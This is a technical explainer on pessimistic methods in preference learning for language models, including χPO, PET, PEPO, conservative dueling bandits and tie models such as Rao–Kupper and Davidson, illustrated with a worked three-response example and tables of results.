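Let γ be an upper bound on the root-mean-square error of the centred rewards, averaged over the data. The errors for a prompt average to zero under the data policy, and from this Lee and colleagues derive that the error for a single response a is at most

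√(1 / π_data(a) − 1) × γ

Given the shares of A, B and C in the eleven comparisons, the margins are 1.10γ for A, γ for B and 4.58γ for C. If A is the best response, subtracting each margin from the estimated reward before choosing limits the shortfall to 2.2γ, twice A's margin. Under greedy choice, the limit on the shortfall is 9.2γ, because greedy choice might select C. If we cap C's estimated reward at 3, the pessimistic rule prefers A to C whenever γ exceeds about 0.46.

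The learner must know both γ and the data policy to compute these margins, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may be a problem. Their bounds on γ are for data in which raters give each response a number, and they leave Bradley–Terry comparisons to future work. They did compare fitting differences between ratings with fitting the ratings themselves. On prompts from seven datasets, with responses from a small Llama model, fitting the differences reduced the shortfall of the selected responses by 10 to 24 per cent when each training prompt had 512 rated responses.

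### Putting the reference into DPO

#### A supervised term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) replaces the fixed set of plausible rewards with a price for implausible ones. For each policy it looks for the reward function r that minimises

η × (the policy's average reward − the baseline policy's average reward − a KL penalty) + loss(r)

where the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. It then chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. A larger η lets the worst-case reward function depart further from the data.

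Suppose the baseline always answers with B, and the policy always gives a response that won w of its n comparisons against B. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the worst-case reward function lowers the response's win rate from w/n to (w − η)/n. With η = 0.5, A's win rate falls from 0.8 to 0.75 and C's from 1 to 0.5. C still ranks above A, because the learner adds the loss back before comparing policies. Among policies that always give one answer, and without the KL penalty, A overtakes C when η exceeds about 0.56.

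The baseline also lets the policy be trained directly. DPO's expression for the reward includes a term Z that is the same for every response to a prompt and is hard to compute. The policy's average reward minus its KL penalty equals Z. The baseline's average reward is Z plus β times the average of log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) over the baseline's responses. Subtracting the second from the first cancels Z and leaves a term that is small when the policy gives the baseline's responses high probability. Minimising that term is supervised training on those responses, so the method amounts to DPO with a supervised loss added.

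Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, dispute that the guarantee holds for language models. The proofs assume a convex class of policies, roughly one in which any mixture of two available policies is also available. Language models with a fixed architecture do not form such a class. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the combined loss can fail to compete with a well-covered policy.

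#### A penalty on coverage

χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation) changes one line of DPO. DPO represents the reward with log z, where z = π(a) / π_ref(a), and χPO uses z + log z. The added z comes from a penalty on the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. When the reference policy produced the data, this divergence equals the coverage coefficient of the earlier sections up to a constant.

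Let ε be the typical error in the estimated gap between two responses drawn from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show that the error in a policy's estimated improvement over the reference is at most about √C(π) × ε, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. Subtracting a penalty of β × C(π) leaves an overestimate of at most

√C(π) × ε − β × C(π) ≤ ε² / (4β)

whatever the policy. The penalised estimate is therefore a lower bound on the improvement, apart from a small amount that shrinks as the data grow. A KL penalty grows too slowly with C(π) to ensure this. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, it lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. The limit under χPO is about 11.

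To see the effect on A, B and C, suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability equal to its share of the data, C's estimated reward is capped at 3, and β is 0.5.

| Response | Reference policy | Optimal policy, KL penalty | Optimal policy, χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 28% | 68% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 15% |
| C | 5% | 70% | 17% |

The two policies use the same rewards. χPO still raises C's probability more than threefold, so it limits the shift toward C but doesn't prevent it.

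The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards, pairs of responses that both come from the reference policy, and a policy class that includes the ideal penalised policy. With the right β, the shortfall relative to any policy π* is at most proportional to √(C(π*)/n). The right β depends on C(π*), which the developer may not know, and choosing β without it makes the bound larger by a factor of √C(π*). The bound also contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 400 for R = 3, so the theorem describes how the error scales but is of little use for choosing a sample size.

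Huang and colleagues construct a case where DPO fails for every β. One response has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the data. Two others are very rare, with rewards of 1 and 0. If neither appears in the data, which happens about one time in eight with ten comparisons, the learner may confuse them. With β = 0.1, a learner that confuses them gives the zero-reward response a probability of 94 per cent under DPO and 26 per cent under χPO. A larger β protects DPO from this mistake but keeps it too close to the reference policy. χPO's shortfall relative to the common response shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

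### Training a pessimistic reward model

These methods change how the developer trains the policy. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model instead, so that a developer can maximise its output without any KL penalty. Their procedure, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and trains it further to minimise

(highest value of any policy under r − reference policy's value under r) + β × loss(r)

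The policies here are those that best-of-N sampling can produce. The inner step is easy because selecting the sample with the highest reward is the best such policy for the current reward model.

We can solve a simplified version for A, B and C in which β = 1, the reference always answers B, and any policy is allowed. The solution lowers the rewards of A and C until each has a win rate of 8/11, or 0.73, against B. C loses its lead but still ties with A, because lowering C further would worsen the fit without reducing the highest value, which would then come from A. The policy that is safest against all reward functions in this game answers A 8/11 of the time and C 3/11 of the time. A learner that only maximises the final reward could break the tie in favour of C.

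Xu and colleagues prove that their policy is nearly as good as any best-of-N policy that the data cover, provided the true reward is bounded and the reward model can represent it. They tested PET on summarising Reddit posts, using models with one billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. In best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate against the human summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent.

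The effect was much larger with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, whose score fell to 7.2 per cent. PET prevented this, even though its policy ended very far from the reference, with a KL divergence of 114. PET scored 40.8 per cent, barely higher than the 40.2 per cent that the ordinary model reached with a KL penalty. DPO scored 38.8 per cent, χPO 39.2 and DPO with the supervised term 34.0. PET did better on a film-review task, where 98.3 per cent of its continuations were positive in tone, compared with 95.0 per cent for DPO and 92.8 for χPO. A single small model and an automated judge provide only weak evidence for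 ranking these methods, but the ordinary model's collapse without a penalty is too large to be an artefact of the judge.

### Falling back on the default while learning

All these methods learn from a fixed dataset, so a pessimistic learner cannot find out whether C is any good. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) lets the learner collect new comparisons. In each round, the learner shows a user two items and observes which one they prefer. Comparing uncertain items is informative, but a user who keeps seeing two poor options may leave.

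The constraint uses a trusted baseline item. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, and a pair's score is the score of its better item. At every point, the total score of the pairs shown so far must be at least (1 − α) times the total the baseline would have received. Scores depend only on differences in reward, so the constraint doesn't need absolute rewards.

The learner keeps a budget that starts at zero. It proposes the most informative pair among the items that could still be the best, and calculates an upper limit c on how far the pair's average reward falls short of the best item's. Showing the pair adds at least 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s to the budget, where s is the baseline's score. If the budget would become negative, the learner uses the baseline instead. For example, if the baseline's score is 0.2 and α = 0.05, the learner accepts a proposal in the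 first round only if c is at most 1.24.

The fallback rule pairs the baseline with the most informative partner still in contention, because comparing the baseline with itself would produce a coin flip from which the learner gains no information. The pair is safe with any partner, because the pair's score is at least the baseline's, and each fallback adds αs to the budget. On the running data, the rule would show B with C, which has one comparison, rather than with A, which has ten.

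Deb and colleagues also show what happens without proper anchoring. They apply the safety test from CLUCB, an earlier conservative algorithm for numerical rewards, to comparisons. The test requires a lower bound on total reward, which comparisons cannot provide. In their constructed example, every possible pair is safe, yet the algorithm falls back to the baseline in at least a fraction (1 − α)/2 of the rounds, however long it runs and even if it is given the baseline's exact rewards. With α = 0.05, that is nearly half the rounds.

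Their own algorithm, for rewards that are linear in known features, satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability and falls back a limited number of times. Its regret, the total reward it gives up relative to always showing the best item, grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Satisfying the constraint adds an amount to the regret that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but grows in proportion to 1/α² as the constraint tightens.

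The simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with α = 0.05, which requires the learner's total score to be at least 0.95 times the baseline's. An unconstrained learner's average ratio fell to 0.84 and stayed below the requirement for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's average ratio never fell below 0.99, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. Always choosing the baseline produced 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. The simulations used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires, so the conservative learner's safety in them is an empirical result. The learner must also know the baseline's score, or at least upper and lower limits on it.

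### Poor defaults and missing ones

Reference-based pessimism uses only the evidence that connects a challenger to the default. If C were the default, no amount of evidence from A's comparisons with B could justify replacing it, because A can be compared with C only through B, and B's lower bound against C is zero since C has never lost. Ten of the eleven comparisons would have no effect on the decision.

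A default that almost always loses causes a different kind of waste, because it takes many comparisons to tell strong challengers apart. Suppose one challenger beats the default 98 per cent of the time and another beats it 99 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the second challenger beats the first about two times in three. By the usual standards of statistical testing, telling them apart reliably would take about 2,300 comparisons of each challenger with the default, but only about 70 comparisons of one challenger with the other. A developer can make better use of the data by choosing a strong default and replacing it as better responses emerge.

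The coverage penalties also depend on where the data came from. χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses, and Lee and colleagues' method requires the probability of each response. A developer who downloads a preference dataset may know neither the source of the responses nor their probabilities, since the responses can come from several other models. Barla and colleagues designed their tie-based method to work without this information.

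A default is also less helpful if judges' preferences don't come from rewards. If the preferences form a cycle, a response's margin over the default doesn't determine how it compares with other responses. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then insufficient in general for finding a policy that no opponent beats.

Even when rewards exist, a developer may need a cautious prediction for two challengers, A and C, for instance to decide which of two new models to release. Neither should get the benefit of the doubt. With no comparisons between them and no upper limit on C's reward, the only safe lower bound on the probability that A beats C is zero. The lower bound for C is also close to zero, and a complementary model cannot report both because its two probabilities must sum to one.

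## Ties, indifference and missing information

A model that also predicts ties can give A and C each a near-zero probability of beating the other and assign the remaining probability to a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces such models back to 1960, when Glenn and David added ties to a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that uses the normal distribution. Rao and Kupper added ties to the logistic Bradley–Terry model in 1967, and Davidson proposed a different version in 1970.

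### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

In both models, a response's strength λ is e raised to the power of its reward, so the Bradley–Terry win rate of a over b is λ(a) / (λ(a) + λ(b)).

Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge perceives the reward gap with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived gap is too small. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount the reasoning: a judge whose perception is not sharp enough to detect a small difference has no real preference to express. If the threshold is log θ, with θ at least 1, then

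P(a beats b) = λ(a) / (λ(a) + θλ(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b) − log θ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ(a)λ(b) / [(λ(a) + θλ(b))(λ(b) + θλ(a))]

Davidson started from two conditions instead. The ratio of the two win rates must equal the ratio of the two strengths, as it does under Bradley–Terry, and the probability of a tie must be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win rates. With a tie parameter ν of at least 0, these conditions give

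P(a beats b) = λ(a) / D

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ(a)λ(b)) / D

where D = λ(a) + λ(b) + 2ν√(λ(a)λ(b))

The two models reduce to Bradley–Terry when θ = 1 and ν = 0, respectively. Chen and colleagues choose θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With these values, the models make the following predictions for the reward gap of log 4 between A and B.

| Model | A beats B | B beats A | Tie |
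|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Under Davidson's model, A wins 80 per cent of the comparisons that have a winner, as it does under Bradley–Terry. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because adding ties doesn't distort the assessment of who is better. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the figure is 88 per cent, because the threshold removes a larger share of the weaker response's wins. At a reward gap of 3, the probability of a tie is 0.11 under Rao–Kupper and 0.30 under Davidson.

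### Where the overestimate goes

In both models the two win rates sum to one minus the probability of a tie. Suppose the true win rates are p and q and the true probability of a tie is t, and mark a model's estimates with a hat. Since each set of three probabilities sums to one,

(p − p̂) + (q − q̂) = t̂ − t

A model can therefore underestimate both win rates only if it overestimates the tie probability by the sum of the two underestimates. If judges always pick a winner and A beats B 80 per cent of the time, both tie models in the table are conservative in both directions, but they overestimate the tie probability by 0.35 and 0.44.

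This error is harmless if the learner gets no credit for a tie, but many rating systems give credit. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual treatment of votes in Chatbot Arena, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If a learner scores responses this way, the two scores in each pair sum to one, so the original limit applies again. In Davidson's row of the table, A would score 0.67 and B 0.33, well above B's true win rate of 0.20.

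A high tie probability is also not enough by itself, because the model may have the wrong reward gap. The Rao–Kupper formula makes the requirement easy to state. When judges always pick a winner according to Bradley–Terry, the true win rate is σ(gap) and the estimate is σ(estimated gap − log θ). Both estimated win rates are at or below the truth exactly when

|estimated gap − true gap| ≤ log θ

The threshold thus works as a margin of error on the reward gap. With θ = 3, the margin is 1.10, so the estimates for A and B are conservative in both directions if A's true win rate lies between 0.57 and 0.92.

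On this reading, the tie parameter θ should be larger for pairs with less data. A has an estimated reward of 1.39 and an 80 per cent lower bound of 0.49, so its margin is 0.90 and θ = 2.5. C has a reward capped at 3 and a lower bound of −1.39, so its margin is 4.39 and θ is about 80. No single value suits both responses, because a θ large enough for C would cut A's estimated win rate over B to 0.05, even though A won eight of ten comparisons.

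### Three reasons to predict a tie

A judge may declare a tie because the responses are equally good, or because the judge misses a real difference, as someone without medical training might when one of two answers gives the wrong dose of a drug. A model may also assign probability to a tie because it has too little data to predict a winner. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models describe judges' verdicts, so they cover the first two situations but not the third.

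If judges compare two equally good answers a thousand times, with 250 wins for each and 500 ties, both models fit the results perfectly with a reward gap of zero, θ = 3 and ν = 1. A penalty on large rewards can also give the same reward to two answers that nobody has compared.

| | Compared 1,000 times | Never compared |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted win rate of each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predicted probability of a tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
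| Win rates consistent with the pair's own results (95% confidence) | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0 to 1 |

The predictions are identical for both pairs because the tie probability depends only on the reward gap. They are accurate for the first pair, but either answer in the second might lose every time, so 0.25 is not a valid lower bound on either win rate. Raising the tie parameter until both predicted win rates approach zero would keep the learner from overestimating them for the second pair, but it would also discard a thousand useful comparisons of the first.

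The medical answers could produce the same 250 wins each and 500 ties. Then 0.25 is a correct forecast of how often these judges will prefer each answer, and another thousand of their verdicts would only confirm it. But a doctor might prefer the correct answer every time. More comparisons by the same judges help when there is too little data, but not when the judges lack expertise or the answers are equally good. A developer who records all three situations as "tie" can't tell which ties call for more data.

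Davidson's model suggests a way to add the missing distinction. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* calls it a gated model because the model first determines whether there will be a winner and then, separately, which response wins. The Rao–Kupper model does not separate into these two steps. A designer could keep Davidson's second step and make the probability of a tie depend on how often judges have compared similar responses. Barla and colleagues use a similar idea when they set tie weights from data counts.

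### What predicts ties between chatbots

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, used votes on chatbots to test whether ties depend on the gap in quality. They examined three sets of votes, the largest with 106,000 votes on 55 language models. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the votes were ties. The frequency of ties hardly changed with the difference in the models' ratings, whereas ties should be much more common between models with similar ratings if they came from closeness in quality. Even among the tenth of pairs with the largest differences, ties were only 4 to 11 per cent less likely than usual.

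The question had more effect on whether a vote was a tie. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from zero to five. Ties were 37 per cent more likely for questions rated zero for difficulty and 35 per cent more likely for those rated zero for subjectivity, presumably because most chatbots can answer an easy question correctly and a factual question often has only one right answer. Tang and colleagues also found that four rating systems predicted results better, by 0.5 to 3.0 per cent on average, when they ignored ties while updating the ratings. Removing the same number of votes at random produced no such gain.

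These results count against using a chatbot's overall rating to predict ties. They are weaker evidence against applying the same formulas to individual responses, because a strong and a weak chatbot may give equally good answers to an easy question. A reward model takes the question and the answers as input, so it could give those answers similar scores.

Ameli and colleagues tried to improve the tie models by giving each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter. They used about 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, and 20 per cent of the votes were ties. To limit the number of parameters, they calculated each pair's tie parameter from a short list of numbers for each chatbot. The typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, weighted towards pairs with many votes, was 104 for the Rao–Kupper model with a single tie parameter and 17 for the model with 20 numbers per chatbot.

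Much of that improvement did not carry over to new votes. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the models to 90 per cent of the votes and tested them on the rest, the error was 67 with one tie parameter, 32 with 10 numbers per chatbot and 66 with 20. The most flexible model had 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, and it overfitted. A parameter for each pair can show that two chatbots often tie, but having few votes makes it less reliable without making it larger, so it doesn't supply the wider margin that C needs.

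*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* addresses a related problem in chess, using results from international tournaments between 1995 and 2007. Its models let the frequency of draws depend on how strong the players are, as well as on the difference in strength between them. A reward model could not adopt this approach directly, because comparisons alone don't determine the overall level of the rewards.

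### Why the tie parameter vanishes

The eleven comparisons contain no ties. If the judges were free to declare one, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tie parameter is its no-tie value, θ = 1 or ν = 0, because for any fixed rewards a larger tie parameter lowers the probability of every win and every loss.

A designer can instead fix the tie parameter in advance and fit only the rewards. The table gives the results for A's eight wins and two losses against B.

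| Model | Fitted reward gap | A beats B | B beats A | Tie | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −5.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.21 | −8.96 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2.77 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | −10.01 |

Both tie models fit worse than Bradley–Terry and give win rates below the observed frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. But their fitted reward gap between A and B is larger, because fitting A's eight wins takes a larger gap when some probability goes to ties. Reward learning uses these rewards, so an imposed tie parameter can lower the predicted win rates while making the trained policy favor A more strongly. In training with a KL penalty of β = 1, the Bradley–Terry rewards multiply the odds of answering A rather than B by 4, the Rao–Kupper rewards by 9.4 and the Davidson rewards by 16.

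It does not help with C, because the probability of C's one win still rises towards 1 as C's reward grows. The fitted gap between C and B therefore remains unbounded, and the predicted probability of a tie between them is zero. The model adds slack only to the pair with ten comparisons, even though C and B have been compared just once.

Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, keeps such gaps finite by adding a fraction of a win to each side of every pair that has met. Yan proves that even with this addition, an estimate with a tie parameter above its no-tie value exists only if the data contain at least one tie. A single tie raises the parameter only slightly. The 2008 National Football League season had one tie, and the tie parameters came out at 1.001 for the Rao–Kupper model and 0.002 for Davidson's. Under either model,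 two equal teams would tie in at most about one game in a thousand.

#### Ties hidden by forced choices

Most preference datasets contain no ties because the judges had to pick a winner. *BayesJudge* showed that such datasets are compatible with almost any tie rate.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate how hidden ties affect the fitted rewards. They assume the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and settle each hidden tie with a fair coin. The observed win rate is then the true win rate plus half the tie probability. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these records underestimates every reward gap, by at most log((1 + θ²) / 2θ). With θ = 3, a true gap of 1.39 gives an observed win rate of 0.75 and a fitted gap of 1.08.

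Liu and colleagues correct the bias by solving for the true gap during training. For A and B, an observed win rate of 0.80 then implies a gap of 1.74 instead of 1.39. The correction is sensible if the data contain hidden ties. But it also moves rewards further apart, so a designer who adopts it to be cautious ends up with a less cautious policy. The designer must also choose the size of the correction, because θ can't be determined from the records.

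### Experiments with tie labels

Unlike an imposed parameter, each real tie label pulls the reward gap of its pair towards zero. Researchers have measured whether such labels improve predictions and responses, but none of the experiments described here measured pessimism, which is whether estimated win rates stay below the true ones where comparisons are scarce.

#### Ties in DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with each of the two tie models. They tested both versions on translating Chinese and French into English with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

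Chen and colleagues labelled the ties without human judges. The language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For the summaries, they first trained an ordinary DPO model on all the data, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15 per cent of the pairs.

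Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, reduced output quality. The two tie-based versions avoided this drop and reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy. The theory predicts this, because when judges consider two responses equal, the ideal policy keeps the same ratio between their probabilities as the reference policy.

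The difference was larger on held-out Chinese translations, where Chen and colleagues used the reward gaps to classify pairs as clear or tied.

| Training method, β = 0.1 | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of the gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
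| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a win rate near 0 or 1. Training with ties largely corrected this overconfidence, and Davidson's version did about as well as the Rao–Kupper one. This correction requires examples of ties, which keep the policy near its starting point for responses that the data cover. They do not restrain the policy on a response like C, which has one win and no ties. The smaller KL divergence therefore reflects restraint on responses known to be nearly equal and is not evidence that the policy is cautious about responses with little data.

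Chen and colleagues also point out that, on clear pairs alone, the Rao–Kupper version is the same as an existing DPO variant with a fixed offset. That variant requires a larger gap between winner and loser, which is consistent with the larger gaps in the fits for A and B.

#### Ties in reward modelling

Liu and colleagues first tested their approach on simulated judges with a known reward function. A model that used the tie labels estimated the reward gaps more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model fitted with a random winner in place of each tie, and its advantage grew with θ.

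They then applied the correction for hidden ties to Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. A language model with 160 million parameters correctly predicted 53 per cent of held-out preferences when trained with ordinary DPO and 60 per cent when trained with the correction at θ = 5. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, two larger language models acted as judges and chose the corrected version's answers over those of ordinary DPO in 56 and 54 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties.

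In a third experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the same two judges which of the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs contained equally good answers. Llama3-70b marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2-72b marked 3,553. A model trained with these labels did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data increased, and its lead was largest when the data consisted only of ties. When Llama supplied the labels and Qwen judged the answers, the model beat ordinary DPO whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. The results were slightly weaker with the roles reversed.

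One labeller found four times as many ties as the other, which is a reason for caution about tie labels in general. Both counts are also far lower than θ = 5 predicts, the value Liu and colleagues kept for the larger models. At that value, equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time, and the tie rate is still about 20 per cent at a reward gap of 2.9. Earlier estimates that Liu and colleagues cite put more than four-fifths of the dataset's gaps between −0.6 and 2.94. Ties should then make up at least a sixth of the dataset, but the labellers found them in 0.5 and 2.2 per cent of it. So θ = 5 may have improved accuracy as a useful offset in training rather than as a description of how often judges see a tie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human-labelled ties.

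#### Equally good answers in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ordinary reward models treat equally good answers alike. It uses 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts for this, in a part called Ties. One of them asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score for this part requires every correct answer to receive a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers to exceed the spread among the correct ones. A model that gives "red" a reward of 2.0, "green" 1.6 and a wrong answer −1.0 passes without having to predict a tie, because the margin of 2.6 is larger than the spread of 0.4.

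The leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67 and 91 per cent on Ties. The training data made a large difference. Reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model scored 62 per cent when trained on one preference dataset, 56 per cent when trained on another and 88 per cent when trained on both. Ties scores were less closely related to success in best-of-N sampling than the benchmark's average score was, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of similar questions in their best-of-N tests. Some later work leaves Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, drops all 102 Ties prompts because its evaluation needs one right answer per prompt.

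Ties tests indifference between answers known to be correct. One could turn it into a test of pessimism by removing every comparison involving "green" from the training data and keeping hundreds involving "red". The two colours would still be equally good answers, but a pessimistic model should give "green" a lower bound well below that of "red". A model that has learned to treat correct answers alike would instead give them the same reward and score full marks.

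## PEPO: lowering both win rates with a tie outcome

A tie probability that grows as data become scarcer would give C the wide margin it needs. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which Barla and colleagues published in February 2026, adds such a tie to DPO. It also trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours the responses on which they agree. PEPO is designed to work without knowing which policy wrote the responses in the dataset, whereas χPO and DPO with a supervised term both require this knowledge. A revision in May 2026 replaced the tie with a different adjustment to the logistic function, and comparing the two versions helps identify which parts of the method produce caution.

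### Two imaginary ties

If a response won w of its n comparisons with another, PEPO's estimate of its win rate is

w / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding two imaginary comparisons that neither response won. The estimates for the two responses sum to n / (n + 2), and the tie gets the remaining 2 / (n + 2), which shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

| Pair | First response wins | Second response wins | Tie |
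|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| C and B | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and C have never met, so each gets a win rate of zero against the other. A complementary model cannot be this cautious in both directions. B's estimated win rate against C also stays at zero, whereas adding an imaginary win for each side raised it to 0.33.

A single estimate of this kind can still be too high. If A really beats B 60 per cent of the time, A has a 17 per cent chance of winning at least eight comparisons out of ten, which would put the estimate at 0.67 or more. PEPO therefore makes several estimates from separate data and uses the lowest.

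### From the estimates to a policy

The developer splits the comparisons into L subsets of equal size, spreading repeated comparisons of the same pair evenly, and trains one policy on each. These policies are the members of the ensemble. Their training objective is DPO's with a tie added. In Davidson's form, a pair with tie weight τ and reward gap Δ has the win rate

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ) + τe^(−Δ/2)) = σ(Δ − s), where s = log(1 + τe^(Δ/2))

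This is the logistic function shifted by s, so a given win rate requires a larger gap than under Bradley–Terry. The tie weight is larger for pairs with fewer comparisons.

To combine the members, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to a response, multiplies it by a penalty for ties, and rescales the results to sum to one. The output probability of a response a is therefore proportional to

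(lowest π(a) among the members) × e^(−B·t(a)/β)

where t(a) is the tie probability for response a and B is a constant. The result is the policy that would maximise a pessimistic reward minus the usual KL penalty. That reward is the lowest that any member's policy implies for the response, minus B·t(a).

This example leaves out the tie weight and the tie penalty to isolate the effect of the minimum. The reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, β = 1, and reward gaps are capped at 3. Each of two members receives five comparisons of A and B, of which A won four, and one member also receives the comparison that C won. In the other member, training moves A up and B down, leaving C between them.

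| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member that saw C's win | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| Other member | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Minimum, rescaled (February) | 33% | 8% | 59% |
| Minimum after centring (May) | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Ordinary DPO trained on all eleven comparisons would also produce the first row. PEPO lowers C from 80 to 59 per cent because only one member was trained on the comparison C won. C still leads because the member that favours it gives A only 16 per cent, and that is the minimum used for A.

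The May version corrects this by centring. For each member, it takes the log ratio of the member's probability to the reference policy's, then subtracts the average log ratio over the responses in the other members' data. One member's high estimate for C then no longer counts against A, and A ranks first.

If C had won only two comparisons, one in each member's data, both members would give it 80 per cent, and so would PEPO, with or without centring. The estimate w / (n + 2) would still favour A over C within each member, by 0.57 to 0.33. Whether PEPO holds C back in such a case depends on how well the tie weight and the tie penalty make the policy reflect the counts.

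### What the tie does to the rewards

Like a tie parameter imposed on the classical models, PEPO's tie weight lowers the predicted win rates but widens the fitted reward gap, on which the policy depends. To see why, fit the tie model to A's eight wins and two losses. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

P(A beats B) + ½ P(tie) = 0.8

for any fixed tie weight. The tie therefore takes the same amount from A's win rate of 0.8 as from B's 0.2. B loses a larger share of its win rate, so the ratio between the two rises, and the reward gap is the logarithm of that ratio.

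| Model | A beats B | B beats A | Tie | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Tie probability held at 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| Tie weight 0.5, fitted | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.76 |
| Tie weight 1, fitted | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

The second row contains PEPO's intended estimates. Lemma E.1 of the February version derives them by holding the tie probability fixed while differentiating the log-likelihood, but in the model the tie probability falls as the reward gap widens. A tie weight of 0.5 would give the second row if the gap stayed at 1.39, but training would move the gap to 1.76, as in the third row.

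Even the intended estimates would not make the policy more cautious. They multiply both win rates by the same factor, n / (n + 2), which leaves their ratio and the reward gap unchanged. Barla and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix to the February version that one can read the tie weight as a margin, an extra lead the winner must have over the loser.

The tie penalty could lower the probability of poorly tested responses if it were larger for them. A constant penalty has no effect on the output policy, because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which rescaling removes. The language-model experiments used a constant penalty, with B·t(a) set to 0.1 for every response and β set to 0.1, so the factor would be e^(−1), or about 0.37.

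A penalty based on counts would have the opposite problem if it used the constant from the February theory, B = 6e^(3R), where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 3, B is about 48,600. With β = 1, a difference of 0.001 between two responses' tie probabilities would change their odds by a factor of more than 10^21, so the learned rewards would hardly matter.

### The guarantee

PEPO's main theorem applies to the tabular setting, where prompts and responses form finite lists and the policy can give each response any probability. It also assumes Bradley–Terry judgements and rewards within a range R. For N comparisons, the May version bounds the shortfall relative to any policy π*, apart from logarithmic factors, by a multiple of

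√(C(π*) · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N)

where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| is the number of responses and C(π*) is the coverage coefficient of π*. The shortfall is in average reward minus the KL penalty, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the ensemble has about 3.5 log(|X| · |A|² / δ) members.

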